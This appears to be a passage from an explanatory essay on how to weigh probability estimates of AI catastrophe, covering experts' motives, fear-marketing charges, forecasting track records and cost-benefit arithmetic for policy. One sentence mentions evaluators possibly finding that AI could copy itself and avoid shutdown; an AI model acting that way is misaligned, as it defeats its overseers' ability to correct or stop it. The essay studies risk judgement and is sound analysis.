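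Sceptics mainly have their reputations at stake. Someone who has publicly called the danger nonsense will find it embarrassing to announce a 10% risk. Superforecasters have a subtler version of this motive, because many owe their success partly to distrusting predictions of dramatic change, and a high estimate would mean admitting that this habit can fail.

The public's answers about work fit wishful thinking, but they can also be explained without it. Most Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs within ten years, yet only 5% of workers in Anthropic's survey expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030. The questions and dates differ, so both groups could be right. People also know the difficult parts of their own job better than the difficult parts of other people's jobs, and Krizan and Windschitl point out that this kind of self-centred thinking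 can make people optimistic about themselves even when wishes play no part.

### Sam Altman's change of tone

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made public statements about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and in that time OpenAI has become one of the most valuable companies in the world. The Future of Life Institute lists several of his statements up to 2025.

| Date | What Altman said |
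|---|---|
| 2015 | AI will "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" |
| 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us", and Congress should license AI developers |
| 2025 | A rule requiring government approval would be "disastrous", and living through very rapid AI progress will feel "impressive but manageable" |
| September 2026 | There are two ways AI progress "could go very badly" |
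| November 2026 | There must be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can get |

Up to 2025, Altman seems to have worried less as he had more to lose. Motivated reasoning would produce that pattern, but so would strategy, since in 2023 he wanted lawmakers to trust OpenAI while it was young, and by 2025 it was large and he wanted them to leave it alone. He may also have changed his mind honestly, because millions of people had used ChatGPT for over two years without a catastrophe. That was weak evidence about superintelligence, however, and in November 2025 OpenAI still described its risks as potentially catastrophic. His opposition to government approval may reflect a lower opinion of regulators rather than a lower estimate of the risk.

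In 2026 his tone changed back. Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026) reported his warning on 14 September. A day later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) quoted his view that safety must take priority over business pressure in determining how fast the company moves. The call for limits on superintelligence came on 30 November, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

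Altman returned to warning about AI in 2026, which is not what we would expect if his estimate of the risk simply fell as his stake grew. The warnings could be an honest response to the year's rapid progress, or a chief executive's response to public alarm, as the September statements came within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Altman gave no probability in any of these statements, so we can't tell whether or how far his beliefs changed. Anonymous or private answers from the same dates would help to separate what he believed from what he chose to say in public.

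### The charge of fear marketing

When Anthropic staff warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, many critics saw the warning as advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who talk about extinction are telling investors that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented sums, and that such talk distracts from harm AI is already doing. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) likewise argues that the warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

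The critics have some evidence. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. In July it had released a commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI, which Landymore (2026) covered under the headline *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Anthropic evidently thinks that talking about danger doesn't harm its brand.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to the charge that companies exaggerate the danger of AI to make their products look powerful, to distract from present harms, or to bring about rules that only large firms can meet. He considers all three versions clearly false.

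His first argument is that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 round of ESPAI, whose results AI Impacts posted in September 2026. It covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. Over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. This is strong evidence that the worry doesn't depend on owning shares in an AI company, but it doesn't show that the companies believe what they say, since a firm can exaggerate a danger that others sincerely fear.

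Alexander also points out that these leaders gave their warnings before they had AI companies. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, and Altman made his remark about the end of the world the year OpenAI was founded. They had no AI products to sell yet, so they probably didn't invent the fear as marketing. But a leader who has since built a career on AI's enormous power has a stake in that belief, even if it began honestly.

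Finally, he argues that such a plot would be very foolish. The reaction in September supports him. Coxon's post and his colleagues' replies led to a Senate briefing on the danger, and a senator had already proposed banning superintelligence, which the companies hope to build. If fear were a dependable way to sell AI, Google and Meta would probably also use it more.

The critics seem to be wrong about where the warnings come from, but they may be partly right about how companies use them. A company's staff can sincerely fear extinction while its marketing department decides how prominently to mention the risk.

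### How far to discount a stated probability

A reader who suspects a bias can try to correct for it. Thaler's model treats a motive as an extra piece of evidence, which shifts the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A shift of *s* multiplies or divides the odds by *e*^*s*, where *e* is about 2.718. To correct a stated probability, the reader reverses the shift:

corrected odds = stated odds × *e*^*s* if the motive lowered the estimate, or stated odds ÷ *e*^*s* if it raised the estimate

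A stated probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.111. If a motive shifted the log-odds by 1, the corrected odds are 0.302 or 0.041, depending on the direction of the shift, which gives a probability of 23% or 4%. The table compares this with a shift of 0.18, the change in log-odds from 50% to 54.5% in Thaler's experiment.

| Stated | Shift of 0.18, motive raised or lowered it | Shift of 1, motive raised or lowered it |
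|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% or 1.2% | 0.4% or 2.7% |
| 10% | 8.5% or 11.7% | 4% or 23% |
| 25% | 22% or 29% | 11% or 48% |

A bias as small as the one Thaler measured would hardly matter, given how much wording and rounding change the answers. But his participants reacted to single messages about questions that didn't affect their careers. Someone who reads hundreds of reports over ten years, with a slight bias each time, could end up much further off, so a shift of 1 isn't absurd.

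The direction of the bias matters more than its size, and nobody knows the direction for people who build AI. A reader who thinks both directions are equally likely would average 23% and 4% to get 13.5%, so suspecting motivated reasoning is not in itself a reason to lower an estimate.

The same method can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement about AI could be due to motives. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If motives had pushed each group away from the other by one unit of log-odds, the corrected figures would be 0.33% and 8.4%, and the concerned group's estimate would still be about 25 times the sceptics'. To account for the whole gap, the two biases would have to add up to more than 5 units, which would multiply the odds by about 200. None of the experiments suggests a bias that large.

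Many warnings come without a number. Such a warning should move a listener only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the risk were high than if it were low. The next table illustrates this with invented figures, for a listener who starts out thinking high and low risk are equally likely.

| Speaker who gives a warning | Chance of warning if risk is high | Chance of warning if risk is low | Ratio | Listener's new probability of high risk |
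|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no stake | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Someone who gains from alarm | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| Someone who gains from calm | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% |

A warning is still weak evidence of danger when the speaker profits from alarm, and it is especially strong evidence when the speaker profits from calm. The listener's view of the speaker's motive can therefore matter more than the warning itself. If ten people who gain from alarm gave independent warnings, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 18, and the listener would put the probability of danger at 95%. But ten colleagues with the same employer and shares aren't independent, so the tenth warning adds little to the first.

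Actions that set a company back are harder to explain as marketing than statements are. Landymore reports that on the day of Altman's call for limits, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. A company that only wanted to sound worried would be less likely to accept such a delay. The delay isn't conclusive evidence of sincerity, though, because a short one also brings good publicity.

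Having a motive to hold a belief does not make the belief false. A smoke alarm salesman profits from saying that a house is a fire risk, but its wiring may still be faulty. His motive is a reason to trust his word less, but an electrician can inspect the wiring. Motives matter most when an expert gives only a number and there is nothing else to examine.

### Remedies

Anonymous surveys make it safer to contradict an employer or a community, so they should reduce strategic statements. They do little about motivated reasoning, because a person who sincerely holds a belief will give the same answer in private, however they came to hold it. If anonymous answers from AI company staff differed sharply from their public ones, that would be evidence of strategy, but matching answers would not rule out motivated reasoning.

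Disclosing shares, grants and employers helps readers more than it helps the person disclosing them. Readers learn that a motive exists, but not how strong it is or, for AI builders, in which direction it biases their judgement. Warning people about their own bias doesn't seem to help them. When Babcock and Loewenstein told the parties to the imaginary lawsuit about the bias, the parties' predictions didn't improve. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. The same may be true of people who accuse the other side in the AI debate of motivated reasoning.

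Another remedy is for people to state in advance what evidence would change their minds. This makes uneven scrutiny harder, because they must set the standard before they know whether they will like the result. The participants in the adversarial collaboration did this in 2023, for questions that close in 2030. But a commitment can't correct a bias that is already in the starting estimate, and people can still argue about whether the evidence met the standard. Timing seems to matter for other remedies too. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements were less biased, but only if they learned this before they saw the information. Most AI experts have been reading about the danger for years, so asking them to justify their judgements now may come too late to reduce bias.

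Babcock and colleagues did find one remedy that worked. They asked half of their participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. Among those who made a list, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of $4,676, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with $21,783 among the rest. Only 4% of the pairs who made lists failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The experiment had only 49 pairs, however, and participants also read in the instructions that awards often disappoint both sides, which may have led some to adjust their predictions.

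Participants in the adversarial collaboration summarised their opponents' positions, and their estimates hardly moved. This was only a partial test of the remedy, because summarising an opponent's case is easier than admitting the weaknesses of one's own. Still, one might have expected the gap to narrow more if self-serving bias had caused most of it. A survey organiser could test the remedy properly by asking a random half of respondents, before they give an estimate, to write down the best reasons why it might be wrong.

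The lawsuit experiments also suggest how to measure the effect of an AI career on people's estimates. Researchers could ask students for their estimates before they apply for jobs and again two years later. The best comparison would be between applicants narrowly accepted by an AI company or a safety organisation and those narrowly rejected. The two groups should have started with similar beliefs, so a later gap would probably come from the job. It could reflect what people learned there as well as what they wanted to believe, and researchers could use Thaler's test to tell the two apart.

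## Track records, and whether the probabilities can guide decisions

Readers could judge a forecaster better by a record of past accuracy than by guessing at motives. Nobody has such a record on AI catastrophe, but many of the people who estimate the risk have also made forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known. Critics argue that even an excellent record on those forecasts would not justify basing policy on the risk estimates.

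### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the XPT's organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at the 3rd percentile of participants.

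Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to what then happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

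The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But the same general advance in language models probably produced all four, so the true factor may not be much higher than the olympiad's ratio of almost 4 to 1.

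Experts' forecasts on climate technology were less accurate than superforecasters' because experts expected faster change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. Experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did on AI, which made their forecasts more accurate there.

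Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours these rules. A rule that always predicts no change will be right about catastrophes until one happens, so its success doesn't justify a low estimate of the risk.

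The organisers had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters are more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This is evidence against a strong link, but with at most 169 people, a correlation of 0.1 would be hard to tell from chance. The accuracy score also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. More of the AI questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

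### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

LEAP's forecasts are newer, and events have overtaken some of them faster. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one when the survey ran. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, and a quarter gave less than 30%. A summary by Bazir puts the experts' figure for 2030 at 20%.

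The first solution came within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem and that the proof was checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

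LEAP's question resolves based on a report from the Clay Institute, so the official answer may come later than the proofs. Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a single surprise doesn't show that the experts forecast badly. The speed is stronger evidence against them, because if they thought the chance was the same each year, 20% by the end of 2030 implies only about 5% by the end of 2026. The second proof adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same rise in AI ability probably produced both.

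Access to unreleased models evidently doesn't guarantee a good forecast of what they will do. OpenAI had set its model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any".

The experts also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of problems like those that might take a mathematics doctoral student several days. In September 2025 the best score on its first three levels was 24.8%. The median expert expected 75% by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs suggest that 75% by 2030 was too low, because both problems had gone unsolved for decades, though the proofs don't test the forecast directly.

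The third comparison uses the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the time horizon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR reported 3.1 hours, which was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year and close to the experts' 3.4.

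Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have passed the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours before the end of May and reached eight hours in October 2026. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030.

This is an extrapolation, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The pace of improvement is better established than any single time horizon. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people need for each task changes the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error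 in those human times, however, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the time horizon at 50% reliability would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledges that a new model had reached about 12 hours by early March, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

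Forecasts of AI aren't always too low, though. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who answered a survey about AI in 2025 were collectively about right on test scores. They underestimated the growth of companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They were forecasting only one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting five.

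Most of the surprises also came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model by trial and error. METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Forecasters who expected slow progress may still be right about work that depends on judgement.

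### Faster progress and its consequences

Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof is harmless in itself, but it shows that AI can do more than most forecasters expected. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, forecasters must also judge whether such systems will pursue harmful aims, whether developers can correct them, and how governments will react. None of the forecasts that events have tested so far covers these questions.

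LEAP's median forecasts show how a surprise about the speed of AI progress can change estimates of both harm and benefit. The experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. They expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. If someone accepts these figures, considers only these two scenarios, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80% after the events of 2026, their estimated chance of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 8.4%, while the deaths they expect from the three diseases in 2050 fall from 1.42 million to 730,000.

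| | Rapid progress 20% likely | Rapid progress 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4% |
| Expected deaths from the three diseases in 2050 | 1.42 million | 0.73 million |

The risk more than doubles, and the expected deaths from disease fall by almost half. This person can't tell from the forecasts alone whether to be more hopeful or more afraid, because that depends on how they weigh the two changes.

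The results of 2026 should barely change some low estimates of the risk. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in most work by 2100. They mainly doubted that it would turn on humanity, and a mathematical proof isn't evidence either way on that. But they also expected AI to take centuries to replace humans as the main force shaping the future. To the extent that a low estimate for this century relied on slow progress, the 2026 results are a reason to raise it.

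### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such estimates at all. They accept that people can put a probability on a unique event, and they don't mind if researchers or companies do so. But they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's number provides one only if something supports it. They consider three kinds of support and find all of them missing.

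One is a reference class, a set of similar past cases, such as an insurer's records of young drivers. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line based on them would probably give a tiny risk. But that trend line would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

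Forecasters who have no past cases to count can use a tested model instead. No human has seen an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge one occurs. Forecasters have no comparable model for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that doesn't help them estimate whether people would stay in control.

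The remaining reason to trust a forecast would be the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a brilliant record of calling elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens will land within a year. They add that a record can't be used to tell whether someone overestimates rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

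### How well the premises hold up

The claim about records is too strong. The numbers are enormous because the two forecasters answer different questions, and because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about such rare events, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Cruder mistakes show up sooner. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters and is right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. An organiser could therefore find out who exaggerates rare risks in general. It is harder to find out whether skill at judging rare risks carries over to AI, and the comparison with aliens still applies to that problem.

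Narayanan and Kapoor also advise anyone who does use the XPT's estimates to trust the forecasting specialists over the AI experts, because earlier research found that subject experts forecast worse. That advice is weakened by the 2025 review, which found that the two groups were equally accurate overall and that the AI experts were more accurate on AI questions.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, disputes the need for a clear reference class. Its best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still printing confident denials. The example shows that numbers can summarise conflicting evidence about an unusual event. But it is weaker support for estimates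 of something that has never happened, because states had invaded their neighbours many times before and troops at a border are visible.

The lack of a tested model is harder to dispute, but it counts against low estimates as much as high ones. One reader of the essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor have no model behind their own judgement that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They anticipate this objection and reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban, but it is a weaker argument against funding safety research or emergency plans, which restrict nobody. People who live near a danger may also feel that inaction imposes something on them.

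*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accuses the two of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This misses their argument, since they grant that the probabilities are meaningful and deny only that anyone has good grounds for them.

Another reply is that a government can't avoid having an estimate. If it refuses to pay for a precaution, it is treating the risk as too small to justify the cost, even if no official writes down a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that suit "a range of possible estimates", which raises the question, posed in the Metaculus reply, of what range they mean. A word such as "negligible" also expresses an estimate, but an imprecise one. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases about likelihood meant, their answers differed widely.

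Numbers don't always communicate better than words. Lina Khan, then chair of the American Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which astonished experts. The clearer advantage of numbers is that others can check them for contradictions, which they couldn't do with phrases like "extremely unlikely" and "more worried". In an example from the Metaculus reply, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

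### A firm 10% and a fragile one

Two people can give the same probability on different grounds. Ines has tested 1,000 identical valves and 100 failed, so she gives the next one a 10% chance of failing. Omar gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance because of one worrying argument. He thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being right, and he puts the risk at 46% if it is right and 1% if it is wrong.

0.2 × 46% + 0.8 × 1% = 10%

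If another valve fails, Ines's estimate rises from 10% to 10.1%. Omar's falls to 1% if someone refutes the argument and jumps to 46% if someone confirms it. Both should accept the same bets today, but Omar has far more reason to look for evidence before he does anything expensive. Friedman and Zeckhauser, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, argue that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do badly on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's tests of confidence: a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion.

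An estimate can stay the same without being firm in Ines's sense. The participants in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their figures in eight weeks of argument, but those figures weren't based on a large body of test results. Perhaps the participants had heard the arguments before. A better measure of firmness is how far people expect a particular finding to move their estimate. Yael, the collaboration's example of a concerned participant, expected to move from 22.9% to only 30.5% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and to only 19.4% if they didn't. By that measure, her estimate is firmer than Omar's, at least against that piece of evidence.

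### When the exact figure matters

A policy is worth its cost if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss from catastrophe > cost of the policy

Suppose a society values avoiding catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, and is considering two policies. Independent testing of AI systems would cost $50 billion and remove 1% of the risk. A long halt to development would cost $20 trillion in lost growth and medicine and remove 20% of the risk.

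| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss prevented by testing | Expected loss prevented by a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.2 trillion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 30% | $3 trillion | $60 trillion |

Testing is worth its $50 billion cost at any probability above 0.5%, so someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both vote for it without settling their disagreement. The halt breaks even at 10%, so those two people must vote differently. They can't determine who is right from a survey whose median moves from 5% to 10% when the wording changes.

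The probability could be below 0.5%, since the median forecast for extinction among the XPT's superforecasters was 0.38%. But a government would need great confidence in that forecast to refuse testing because of it. If it gave even a 5% chance that the AI experts' 3% was right, and a 95% chance that the superforecasters' 0.38% was, the average would be 0.51%, just enough to justify the cost. Both figures may be far too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor would argue, but a government that relied on that possibility would need its own grounds for a very low number.

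The other quantities in the formula matter as much as the probability. If the halt removed only 5% of the risk, it would prevent an expected loss of $15 trillion even at a 30% probability, so it would no longer be worth $20 trillion. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of such restrictions, no probability of catastrophe could justify it on these grounds. A p(doom) doesn't measure any policy's effect. Another reader of their essay illustrates this with an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of disaster is close to zero only because of the deflection, so it would be absurd to cancel the mission because the risk is low.

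Raising the value of what would be lost has an equally large effect. If the loss is valued at $10,000 trillion, the halt would be worthwhile at any probability of 1% or more. Some people count all the future generations who would never be born and treat the loss as practically infinite. On that valuation, almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

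Whether a 10% estimate is firm or fragile affects the choice when there is time to learn more. At 10%, the halt's expected benefit only equals its cost. Suppose research could settle Omar's argument before he had to choose. He would have a one in five chance of learning that the risk is 46%, in which case a halt would prevent an expected loss of $92 trillion at a cost of $20 trillion, a net gain of $72 trillion. Otherwise he would learn that the risk is 1% and would not pay for a halt. On average, the research is worth 0.2 × $72 trillion, or $14.4 trillion. It would be worth almost nothing to someone whose 10% was as well tested as Ines's.

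Waiting makes sense only if the catastrophe doesn't happen in the meantime and a halt is still possible afterwards. A government that is unsure of either condition can fund the ability to stop later, which costs much less than stopping now. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for something similar.
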